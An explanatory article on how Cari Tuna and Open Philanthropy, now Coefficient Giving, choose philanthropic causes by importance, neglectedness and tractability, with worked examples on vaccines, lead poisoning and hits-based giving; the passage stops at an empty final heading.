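# Cari Tuna on how Open Philanthropy chooses causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability

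## Who is Cari Tuna, and why did she want a method for choosing causes?

Cari Tuna is an American philanthropist and former newspaper reporter. In 2011 she and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, set up the foundation Good Ventures to give away most of their wealth. She also chairs Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which researches where that money could do the most good. Both organisations are known for how they choose causes, meaning problems such as malaria or the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to which a funder commits staff and money for years. They favour causes that are important, that other funders neglect, and that extra money could help solve.

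Tuna grew up in Evansville, Indiana, the daughter of two doctors, and graduated from Yale in 2008 with a degree in political science. She then covered the California economy for the Wall Street Journal, according to *Cari Tuna*, a profile on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with what they give. She met Moskovitz on a blind date in 2009, and in December 2010 they became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their money. Tuna left the newspaper in 2010 or 2011 (accounts differ) to work out how to keep that promise. Moskovitz and Tuna recall in *Our Story* that she treated the job as a reporting assignment, reading up on the history of philanthropy and interviewing hundreds of people in health, science, education and other fields.

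### The advice to follow her passions

Most of the people she asked told the couple to focus on their passions. "They meant well, but that advice didn't get us very far," Moskovitz and Tuna write. This was partly because they had no particular cause they were passionate about. They wanted to do as much good as possible with the money and were open to any field.

Tuna has since made a broader argument about what happens when every rich donor follows the same advice. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, published by the Chronicle of Philanthropy as *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), she said that giving to causes one feels connected to is a valid approach. But if all major donors took it, she said, philanthropy would be "missing some of the biggest opportunities to help others", and the most disadvantaged people would lose most. She had told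 TIME much the same in May. Carbonara (2025), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, quotes her on the drawback of giving only to "the causes that are close to us". The magazine first printed "the things that are important to us" and corrected the quotation a day later. The correction matters because Tuna objects to donors giving only to causes close to them, not to their giving to what they think important.

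Giving to causes close to the donor is a problem because of who has the money. People's passions tend to come from things in their own lives, such as a parent's illness, an old university or a home town, and very few billionaires have lost a child to malaria. If donors follow their experience, their money will go mostly to the problems of rich countries, and a donor without such attachments can do an unusual amount of good by funding what the others neglect. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argues along these lines in the post announcing the organization's new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025), where he writes that the vast majority of giving goes to areas that donors pick from passion or experience. Neither he nor Tuna estimates how much good is lost this way. The argument is a good reason for some large donors to choose causes by comparing them, but it weakens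 as more of them do. Tuna's concession to the other side suggests she accepts this limit.

In Good Ventures' *Key Questions for Every New Donor* (March 2013), Tuna listed common motives for giving: helping friends and neighbours, advancing a cause close to one's heart, expressing a faith, and feeling good. The foundation's primary goal was to improve as many lives as possible by as much as possible, and she counted future lives among them. A donor with that goal treats a cause as a means to it, so research can help them choose between causes.

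### Iodised salt

The couple date the change in their thinking to an early conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a handful of them to donors. Karnofsky told them about iodine deficiency, which is a leading cause of intellectual disability worldwide and is easily prevented by adding iodine to salt. Moskovitz and Tuna, living in the United States, had always taken iodised salt for granted. Now they wondered "how many other problems like this were out there?"

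It is a good example for their purposes because introspection would not have led an American donor to it. The harm is enormous and the remedy is cheap, but people who grew up with the remedy in the kitchen cupboard have no reason to think about either. The question it raised led the couple to approach giving as a search for similar problems. They were assuming that more such problems exist and that a patient outsider can find them, and they had one striking case as evidence.

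They tell this story fourteen years later. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, published on GiveWell's blog in December 2011, Tuna doesn't mention the salt. She says that she came across GiveWell in *The Life You Can Save*, a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, met Karnofsky through a mutual friend, and admired the rigour and openness of GiveWell's research. She had joined GiveWell's board that April. The post announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's top two recommendations. It also set two priorities for Good Ventures: to learn how to do as much good as possible with its resources, and to become "a great resource for other people who care about improving our world".

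Six months later she opened the foundation's own blog. In *Our Vision, Mission & Initial Approach to Giving*, Tuna called the couple's lack of preconceptions a "blank slate" and an asset, and said they would spend a long time reflecting and experimenting before they settled on causes. But the same post already picked out three approaches to start with: cost-effective ways of improving quality of life, public policies that protect or expand personal freedom, and greater effectiveness and transparency among charities. Two of the foundation's grants in 2012 supported marriage equality and drug policy reform, which Good Ventures' *Learning Grants in Policy Advocacy* calls "causes we find compelling". A sceptic could fairly ask how finding a cause compelling differs from having a passion for it. Tuna would presumably answer that the grants were small and that she made them to learn.

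### Learning before committing

Tuna called these early grants "learning grants". In her post on advocacy, she reasoned that influencing policy could be among the most powerful things a donor does, because governments spend so much, but she knew little about how philanthropists do it. So Good Ventures gave $150,000 to the Drug Policy Alliance, which she took to be the leading nonprofit in its field, and let the Alliance decide how to spend it. Good Ventures' *Drug Policy Alliance* describes the purpose as learning more about a promising organisation or cause. Tuna also said, in a comment under her guest post, that the early grants together should expose the foundation to many promising areas and to different ways of working, such as research, technology development and direct services.

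*Near-Term Grantmaking* (Karnofsky, 2013) describes several ways a donor can learn from making grants. Organisations tell a supporter things they would not tell someone who was only evaluating them. A grant can also pay directly for work that produces information. Karnofsky hoped a $50,000 grant to the Millions Saved project would do this, as part of a study of philanthropy's history. Finally, a grant can serve as an experiment, in which the funder acts on a belief and watches the result. He was wary of this last use because tracing what a grant achieved is a big job, and "it's easy to learn nothing" without doing it.

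Good Ventures also helped fund other funders' projects, including a Gates Foundation effort to slow the spread of drug-resistant malaria in Myanmar. Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray (2015), in *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case study, explain that this let a young foundation watch how funders with large full-time staffs made and evaluated decisions, and find promising projects that others had already vetted. It is a rather expensive way to do research, since a commissioned study can sometimes supply the same facts for less. However, the sums were small relative to the fortune, and a grant made for learning may do some good even when the funder learns little from it.

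To compare whole causes, Tuna and GiveWell built what Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray call a "funnel". Many problems got a shallow investigation, a quick write-up meant mainly for internal readers. Some of them went on to a medium-depth study, and a few to a deep one. They were looking for the areas with the greatest need, proven solutions and relatively little funding. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, reserved the term "deep dives" for work thorough enough to be heading towards major recommendations. Because each first look is quick, a funder can consider many problems this way, but a cause that makes a poor impression on a hurried reader may never get a second look.

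### Who researches, who recommends and who pays

The organisation that ran this funnel has changed its name three times and its legal status once. It began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs, which looked beyond the well-evidenced charities that GiveWell already recommended. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* dates GiveWell Labs to September 2011. In June 2012, after Tuna had spent a year talking to philanthropists and their advisers, GiveWell and Good Ventures announced that they would "act as a single team". Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they would keep one list of priorities where their interests overlapped, divide the work by consensus, and pass funding requests through a common process, while each kept full authority over its own money. Tuna's companion post for Good Ventures, *Teaming Up With GiveWell*, also stresses that the two kept separate boards and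 funds.

In practice, GiveWell and Good Ventures assessed possible grants together, and Good Ventures decided which to make and funded them. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that if GiveWell badly wanted a grant to be made and Good Ventures did not, GiveWell might take the idea to other donors.

In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* explains "open" as meaning both open to many possible causes and open about the work itself. The project was then "only a brand", with a logo and a website, and its staff formally belonged to either Good Ventures or GiveWell. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

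Today Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants, while Good Ventures, which no longer has staff, supplies most of the money. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz chose this arrangement over an in-house team because they always meant the research to serve any donor with similar principles. But for most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

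GiveWell is now a separate body that recommends charities to Coefficient Giving and to the public. Tuna co-founded the foundation that provides the money, chairs Coefficient Giving, which advises that foundation, and sits on GiveWell's board. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's board. The organisations are legally separate, which is useful to other donors, but these ties make the separation a weaker check on Tuna herself.

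### The money, and other people's money

Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and was on track in September 2026 to give $2 billion that year. In 2025, it directed just over $1 billion, then a record.

The pace of giving is still rising. On 30 November 2026 Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money that brings Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. That is nearly two-thirds as much as Coefficient Giving had given to all causes since it began. Of this, $2 billion is for malaria, and in a change from earlier practice, Coefficient Giving will hand that money to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself. Reid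 attributes the hurry partly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster and partly to his expectation that global health will receive far more money in the coming years. A dollar should therefore save more lives now than it will once other funders have taken up the cheapest opportunities. Grants still lag behind commitments. By the date of Reid's post, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, for about $373 million of the $1 billion it had promised for that year.

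When Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, it also turned towards other donors, the second priority in Tuna's 2011 post. She told the Associated Press that being a resource for many donors had "always been a vision of mine". She explained to Stanford PACS that this had to wait because the team needed all its capacity in the early years to help her and Moskovitz give. Coefficient Giving now offers free advice to major donors. It sets no firm minimum, though in his announcement Berger invited those who expect to give more than $250,000 a year. Some donors want a list of grants to choose from, while others want to learn about a field or get legal and administrative help. The organisation has also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Twelve partners committed over $125 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning.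 In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund with Good Ventures and two other donors to help poorer countries adapt their health systems as foreign aid falls (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million in 2025, more than double the previous year. That is roughly a fifth of the total. It is harder to tell whether the advice changes the minds of donors who would otherwise have followed their passions. Berger recounts that the lead fund came about when a donor who had already chosen lead as a cause suggested pooling money, so that donor seems to have already agreed with the choice rather than been persuaded.

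### Tuna's words and her staff's

Tuna has published little under her own name. The index of the old Good Ventures blog credits her with fifteen posts, one of them co-written, all dating from between June 2012 and December 2014. Most concern particular grants. Her later views come from interviews and from letters she signed with Moskovitz, which share some of the same wording. For example, her remark about well-meant advice on passions appears word for word in both the founders' letter and the Stanford interview. She also spoke in recorded talks with the philosopher William MacAskill at an effective altruism conference in August 2016 and with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford in 2025. According to Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing*, the Stanford talk covered choosing causes and the value and limits of measuring impact.

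Other people developed most of the theory. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years and left in 2024, wrote many of the essays that explain how it chooses causes and takes risks, and Berger has written the main statements since. Good Ventures often reposted such pieces on its blog, so an essay on Tuna's site may not be hers. As chair and principal donor, though, she has backed the method with her money.

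## How do importance, neglectedness and tractability single out a cause?

Tuna and the staff she funds want to know where an extra dollar would do the most good. They can rarely measure this for a whole cause, so they estimate it from importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are easier to judge. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* defines a problem's importance by how many individuals it affects, how deeply it affects them, and how much good a major breakthrough would do. A cause is neglected if it gets little support from others, particularly other large philanthropists, relative to its importance. It is tractable if a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress.

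These are the staff's definitions rather than Tuna's. Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Staff put the criteria more plainly when they take a first, shallow look at a cause, asking how important it is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. They want causes that are strong on "some combination" of the three, with no fixed weights. Open Philanthropy cited such a combination when it made AI risks a high priority in 2016.

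Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she and her colleagues try to consider all three criteria together. She said neglect alone is not a good enough reason to fund something, since other funders may have left a problem alone because it is "genuinely hard to make progress on". When an opportunity is risky or uncertain, Tuna and her colleagues look for evidence that it is tractable, which she said helps separate "a speculative bet from a pure leap of faith". They look for a credible theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to the result), people with the right expertise working on the problem, and the possibility of some incremental progress even if the final goal is distant.

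These are sensible things to look for, but a funder can't tell from them how much progress a given sum would buy. A field can have able people, a good plan and steady small advances and still be decades from success. To compare causes, someone has to put numbers on the criteria.

### Multiplying the criteria

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned the criteria into a formula, which the EA Forum credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance is called "scale" and tractability "solvability". Each criterion becomes a ratio:

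good done / extra dollar =
(good done / % of problem solved) [importance]
× (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) [tractability]
× (% increase in resources / extra dollar) [neglectedness]

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness here depends only on current spending, because a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a big one. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling its total budget would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, this might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a slow one.

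Two hypothetical diseases, A and B, each cause the loss of 10 million years of healthy life a year. Funders spend $100 million a year on disease A and $10 billion on disease B, and doubling the spending on either would prevent 10% of its harm. The last column changes one assumption about disease A.

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease A, if harder to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy life-years lost | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
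| Current spending | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share solved by doubling it | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Life-years saved | 1 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Cost per life-year | $100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Disease A looks a hundred times better than disease B because it is a hundred times more neglected. That advantage disappears if doubling disease A's budget would solve only 0.1% of the problem, which illustrates Tuna's warning. A funder can often look up a disease's burden and the spending on it, but has to forecast the share of the problem that more money would solve, and that share can vary as widely as the budgets do.

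80,000 Hours prefers to score each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, and add the scores. On its scales, disease A gets 22 points and disease B gets 18. The organisation has "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking only when the gap is four points or more, a hundredfold difference. It treats smaller gaps as closer to a toss-up, so the formula is a tool for finding very large differences.

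### Equalising marginal returns

A funder with several good causes must also decide how much to give each. Emily Oehlsen, then a managing director at Open Philanthropy, explained its answer in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024), published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. The answer is a rule from economics called equalising marginal returns. If the next dollar would do more good in one cause than in another, the funder should move money towards the first. As the cheapest opportunities in the first cause run out, the next dollar does less good there, and the funder should stop moving money when it would do equal good in both.

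Oehlsen illustrates the rule with malaria and childhood cancer. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed roughly 7,420 in high-income countries. Preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child per year, far less than cancer treatment. A funder that wants to save children's lives should therefore start with malaria and turn to cancer only when the remaining opportunities in malaria are no better than those in cancer. A large enough funder would eventually fund both, but no existing philanthropic organisation is that large.

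Most comparisons are harder than this because the benefits differ in kind. To compare better health with higher income, Open Philanthropy converts both into a common unit, the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500. The value of a rise in income is then

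$50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + proportional rise) × number of years.

Staff value doubling one person's income for a year at about $35,000. They value a year of healthy life at roughly three times that, or $100,000, after reviewing studies of how much income people would give up for a longer life. Most of those studies put the value of an extra healthy year at between half and ten times a person's annual income, so staff chose the $100,000 figure from a wide range.

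A common unit let Open Philanthropy set a single bar for grants in global health and wellbeing. According to a 2021 technical update, the bar was a return of 100 times the cost until 2019, and roughly 1,000 times after that. At the later valuation, a grant must save a year of healthy life for about $100. In the example, disease A just qualifies, and disease B misses by a factor of 100.

This works when staff can estimate what a grant would achieve, but with an unfamiliar cause they may not yet know what there is to fund. In such cases, Oehlsen treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness, "not as a separate set of desiderata". So staff use the criteria to look for promising causes, and the bar to help decide whether to make particular grants.

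### Choosing among 84 vaccine targets

Open Philanthropy applied two of the criteria almost mechanically in May 2025. As Coefficient Giving's *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (2025) describes, staff listed 84 infectious diseases and germs that a vaccine might prevent. They measured importance by the years of healthy life that each could cost in 2050, because new science takes about 20 years to become a usable technology. For neglectedness, they divided current research funding by that burden. These are five of the seven largest targets:

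| Target | Healthy life-years lost in 2050 (forecast) | Research funding a year | Funding per life-year | Vaccines widely available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 18.4 million | $1,541 million | $83.70 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis | 24.8 million | $795 million | $32.00 | 1 |
| Malaria | 33.5 million | $703 million | $21.00 | 2 |
| Strep A | 17.4 million | $14 million | $1.20 | 0 |
| Hepatitis C | 21.8 million | $18 million | $0.80 | 0 |

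(The listed funding and burden for strep A actually work out at about 80 cents, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

HIV research gets about a hundred times as much money per life-year as hepatitis C research. But when staff asked why, they found that the last two columns needed a lot of interpretation. HIV has no vaccine despite that funding, because the virus mutates quickly and hides in its host's DNA. Staff suspect that long-acting drugs are a better way to reduce the harm. Malaria and tuberculosis have vaccines, but their protection is too brief or too unreliable, so Open Philanthropy funds work on new ones even though both diseases are relatively well funded.

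Hepatitis C is probably less neglected than the funding figures suggest, because the survey that supplied them leaves out research aimed at rich countries' markets, where drug companies have invested heavily. Syphilis, which gets $2.10 per life-year, has a test and a treatment that each cost less than a dollar, so other funders have less reason to pay for a vaccine.

Open Philanthropy later funded vaccine research for strep A, syphilis and hepatitis C. Staff thought all three vaccines were feasible, though they were more confident about strep A than hepatitis C. They also credit people in global health with pointing them to syphilis and to rheumatic fever, which strep A causes. The calculation took little effort and helped staff find good questions. If they had funded diseases in order of neglect, they would have passed over malaria and tuberculosis, as well as any disease too new to have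 a record, as HIV was in 1980.

### Lead poisoning

On lead poisoning all three criteria pointed the same way, and Tuna regrets how long the organisation took to act on them.

The harm from lead is very large. Oehlsen cites an estimate that lead causes about 900,000 deaths and the loss of 22 million years of healthy life each year, mostly by contributing to heart disease, mental disorders and kidney disease. Later estimates range from 1.57 million to 5.5 million deaths. Even the lowest estimate puts deaths from lead slightly above those from HIV/AIDS. In poorer countries with good enough data, 49% of children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In Flint, Michigan, the centre of a notorious lead scandal, about 3% did in 2016.

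Very little money went towards the problem. Oehlsen estimates spending at $10–15 million a year, or about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. There was also some evidence that money could help. In Bangladesh, traders had been brightening turmeric with lead chromate. Researchers tested market samples and pressed suppliers to stop, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

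Tuna told Stanford PACS that her team first identified lead as a potential focus area in 2019. It was slow to act "for a variety of reasons", but she named only one, that the team had decided to wait for more data and research. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, was also late, and says it hadn't noticed lead until about April 2021, when it helped raise the alarm.

Open Philanthropy did make some grants during the wait, on GiveWell's advice. Oehlsen says that it gave $8 million in 2021 to Pure Earth, a charity that works on lead and other pollution, but the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Pure Earth* lists $2.13 million. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for research on how lead affects schooling and incomes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Global Development*.

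Open Philanthropy made its large commitment in September 2024, when it granted $20 million to the new Lead Exposure Action Fund, according to its *LEAF*. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* estimates that philanthropists spent roughly $15 million a year on lead before the fund began. The fund's partners have committed over $125 million, more than eight times that annual amount. Tuna is proud of the expansion, but lead does irreversible harm to children's brains and bodies, and she says "those are years we can't get back".

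The criteria worked well here, since they pointed staff to lead two years before the Center for Global Development raised the alarm. But they included no rule for when to stop studying a cause and start funding it. This is a particular problem for neglected causes, because when hardly anyone funds a field, hardly anyone produces evidence about what works in it, so a funder that waits for such evidence may wait a long time. Other donors weren't filling the gap either. Philanthropic funding for work on lead in poorer countries rose only from less than $10 million a year to just over $11 million in 2023.

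The bar for grants suggests that Open Philanthropy needed little certainty. Preventing 1% of lead's harm would save about 220,000 years of healthy life annually. At the bar of $100 per healthy year, that would be worth $22 million a year, more than the whole field was spending. Nobody knew whether $22 million would achieve this much, but the possibility was a good reason to pay for trials and blood surveys immediately.

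The wait had some value, because the results from Bangladesh came in during those years and strengthened the case for the fund. Tuna also chose this example with hindsight, and an outsider can't see how often waiting kept the organisation out of a bad cause. Still, the organisation now funds action and research together. In June 2026 it joined the Center for Global Development in offering up to $5 million for further studies, because "there's still much that we don't know" (Center for Global Development, *Round 2*, 2026).

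### Is neglect a good sign?

Critics have mostly objected to neglectedness. In *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an EA Forum contributor imagines that all donors share the same values, are well informed and follow Oehlsen's rule. These donors would already have moved their money until the next dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. A newcomer would gain nothing by picking the least funded of these causes, and any cause without funding would not deserve it. Real donors are less rational than this, but they do have some knowledge, so if two causes look equally important and tractable and one gets far less money, other funders may have found a problem with the less funded one that the newcomer hasn't.

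80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It thinks such neglect is common because society is far from efficient at doing good. The forum post offers a better test, which is to look for a cause of the neglect that is unrelated to how much good money would do. For example, other donors might care less about the people affected.

Open Philanthropy already does something like this. Oehlsen says its staff look for problems that markets and democracies tend to neglect because the people who suffer from them have little money or no vote. Tuna explains the neglect of diseases of poverty the same way. Lead clearly fits this explanation, since over 95% of its burden falls outside high-income countries. A syphilis vaccine fits less well, because cheap treatment is a legitimate reason to spend less on it.

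A second objection is that the first dollars in a field may do less good than later ones. The forum post *Against neglectedness* points to problems such as inventing a vaccine, where most of the benefit arrives only when the last piece of work is finished. *A cause can be too neglected* notes that somebody must pay set-up costs before a new field achieves much. Donny Feng argues that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. His example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity.

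80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are normal for whole problems, though returns may increase at very small scales. The formula also doesn't depend on diminishing returns. If doubling a tiny budget would achieve nothing, the cause should get a low score for tractability, which cancels its advantage in neglectedness. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft reply from October 2025, similarly argues that many of the critiques apply to the informal version of the framework, which people use intuitively.

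That defence works only if people estimate tractability separately for each cause, and they often don't. According to the first forum post, 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem it ranked. When that score barely varies, neglectedness has a large influence on the ranking, much as disease A wins easily if nobody checks the 10%. Oehlsen admits to a similar difficulty at Open Philanthropy, where tractability is usually the hardest criterion to assess and many causes end up in a "vague, middling range".

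### Judgement behind the scores

*Against neglectedness* dismisses the formula as good done per dollar "in fancy clothing", because its middle terms cancel. On this view, anyone who can fill in all three terms already knows the good done per dollar and could have estimated it directly. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* recommends estimating it directly with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from explicit guesses that outsiders can check one by one.

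A problem's score also depends on how people define it. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could raise or lower a score by changing what the problem includes.

Judging importance also involves choices about which outcomes to count. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, observes that in practice the organisation's method for comparing outcomes covers only higher incomes and added years of life. Oehlsen agrees that other outcomes matter too, but defends these two as a starting point that captures much of what the global poor need.

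The best reply to the charge of false precision is that people can sometimes estimate the parts of a calculation when they can't estimate the whole. A researcher may have no idea what $1,000 would achieve against a disease but can still find its death toll and its budget, and ask experts what twice the money would do. 80,000 Hours adds that its staff don't simply follow the totals, which should be taken with "a lot of salt". This is a fair defence of using the framework to narrow a long list. For a commitment of hundreds of millions of dollars, a direct estimate with its assumptions written out is better wherever one is possible, and Open Philanthropy's bar for global health grants requires something close to that.

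Oehlsen also worries that a method built on comparing small additions of money may overrate modest, predictable gains and miss the chance to transform a field. More careful arithmetic would not remove this worry. Her example is basic science, where nobody can yet trace the path from a grant to a benefit.

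## Why fund work that will probably fail, and can outsiders check the reasoning?

Oehlsen's worry about basic science applies to any project that is unlikely to succeed but would bring large benefits if it did. Karnofsky had already argued for funding such projects in *Hits-based giving*, an April 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for the failures. He was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough. To find a grant's expected value, a funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

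Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he would rank them equally. Most funders he had met strongly preferred either big risks or proven projects, while he was willing to fund either. Tuna takes the same position. She told Stanford PACS that "we don't have an inherent bias towards high-risk giving", and that the money goes to both proven work, such as delivering malaria medicine, and speculative work, such as basic science.

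Tuna and Karnofsky nevertheless both think that philanthropists are unusually well placed to take risks. Tuna argues that governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders, while a foundation faces fewer such constraints. It can therefore support research that might take decades to produce results, or that few people find appealing. Karnofsky made much the same argument ten years earlier, and compared philanthropy to venture capital, where investors back many failures for each success.

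Tuna admits that this freedom is uncomfortable, because "you're constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet". It also removes a check, because nobody can dismiss a donor the way voters and shareholders can get rid of people who take bad risks with their money.

### The pill and the Green Revolution

Tuna cites two historical examples, the early research on the birth control pill and the new farming technology of the Green Revolution, which greatly raised harvests in poorer countries. She says that both looked speculative at the time, and that a portfolio with one such success would be extraordinary even if its other bets failed.

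Karnofsky's post gives the same examples and reasoning in more detail. He credits the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research with starting the Green Revolution, and quotes a claim that it saved over a billion people from starvation. Citing the writer Jonathan Eig, he says the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the pill. He also includes the American donors who spent decades building a conservative legal movement when they couldn't predict whether it would work. He chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether good or bad.

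An obvious problem is survivorship bias, since people remember the successful gambles and forget the others. Karnofsky acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that each of these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue, so he wasn't picking winners from a vast crowd. This helps a little, but there were many issues, each with its own short list, and he has no count of the failures. The size of the Green Revolution is a better defence. If philanthropy deserves even a hundredth of the credit for saving a billion people, that is ten million lives, which would justify a great many failed projects.

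So the history is decent evidence that hits happen and can be very large, but much weaker evidence that a funder today can pick them. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, an EA Forum contributor offered $1,500 to anyone who would study how often Open Philanthropy's grants succeed.

### Habits to give up

Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits has to drop several habits that are sensible elsewhere, such as asking for strong evidence before making a grant. Good evidence is expensive, so by the time it exists, other funders have usually explored the idea. Deferring to experts causes a similar problem, because a neglected idea is often one that most experts don't yet accept, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert at all agreed. The funder also shouldn't avoid controversy. Karnofsky thought governments and other funders had neglected research on the pill because it was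 highly controversial.

Two of Karnofsky's other recommendations are harder for an outsider to accept. He didn't expect staff to be able to justify every grant in writing, because he feared that requiring this would lead them to avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. He also didn't want to make avoiding conflicts of interest a very high priority. He shared a house with friends from the effective altruism movement, and many of his colleagues were friends with the people best suited to advise them or to receive grants. He argued that Open Philanthropy would lose some of its best ideas if these people had to stand aside. Instead, staff would disclose relevant connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the grantee.

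Instead, Karnofsky relied on people who know a field very well. He wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, since a compromise among many is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In 2016 both Tuna and Karnofsky still had to approve every grant recommendation. The long-term aim was to let the best-informed person on each cause decide largely alone. Lewis Bollard, for example, would set the strategy on farm animals. Tuna and Karnofsky would question staff closely at first, and less as trust grew.

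Tuna now says the organisation manages uncertainty in large part by investing heavily in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgement "because they're closest to the work", which she thinks makes them best at spotting both risks and opportunities. She and her colleagues also look for signs of tractability before they fund a long shot. But they rely on the experts to judge whether a plan is credible too, so the method depends heavily on choosing the right experts.

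### David Baker's proteins

Tuna's example of success is Open Philanthropy's early support for David Baker, a scientist at the University of Washington who designs new proteins by computer. *How Neil King and David Baker are using AI* (Budiman, 2024) reports that Baker's colleague Neil King set out in 2016 to make a universal flu vaccine, one that would protect against all or most strains. King spent over a year applying to federal agencies without success. Two Open Philanthropy programme officers, Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs, heard about the project at a small meeting on flu vaccines and decided to back it.

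Open Philanthropy's staff recommended $11.4 million over five years, according to *University of Washington — Universal Flu Vaccine*. The grant had two purposes. Staff saw an "acceptable probability" that the experiments would produce a better flu vaccine than any available, and thought it highly probable that the grant would improve protein design more generally, through work on Rosetta, Baker's design software. Haydon, in *Open Philanthropy Project awards $11.3M to UW’s Institute for Protein Design*, quotes Somerville as saying that the techniques would be valuable "whether a universal flu vaccine is developed or not".

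By October 2024 there was no universal flu vaccine, though an improved one had reached early human trials. But King's lab had used the same technology to help make a COVID-19 vaccine, which Britain and South Korea approved. It was the first approved medicine designed this way, and it produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies as the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Open Philanthropy had given his work another $3.3 million in 2021, according to its *University of Washington — Protein Design Research (David Baker)*.

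The Nobel Prize is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's contribution, because Baker had invented Rosetta before the grant and the Gates Foundation was already supporting his vaccine work. The grant's effect on King's work is clearer. He calls it "literally life or death for our flu program", and although a grantee has reason to be generous, the federal rejections support his claim. In September 2024 two federal agencies awarded him a combined $70 million for other vaccine projects, so funders with their own experts had come to accept the approach.

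The COVID vaccine wasn't the original goal, but staff had listed faster design of vaccines and treatments in a pandemic as a hoped-for benefit on the original grant page, so they didn't redefine the grant's purpose afterwards to fit the vaccine. They also wrote there that one of the grant's two aims would probably succeed, which suggests that it was less of a gamble than the word "hit" implies.

Tuna says some of the other science grants "have stalled or failed to produce meaningful results". She doesn't name them, so outsiders can't compare the odds staff gave those grants with the odds they gave Baker.

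### Ten risky grants

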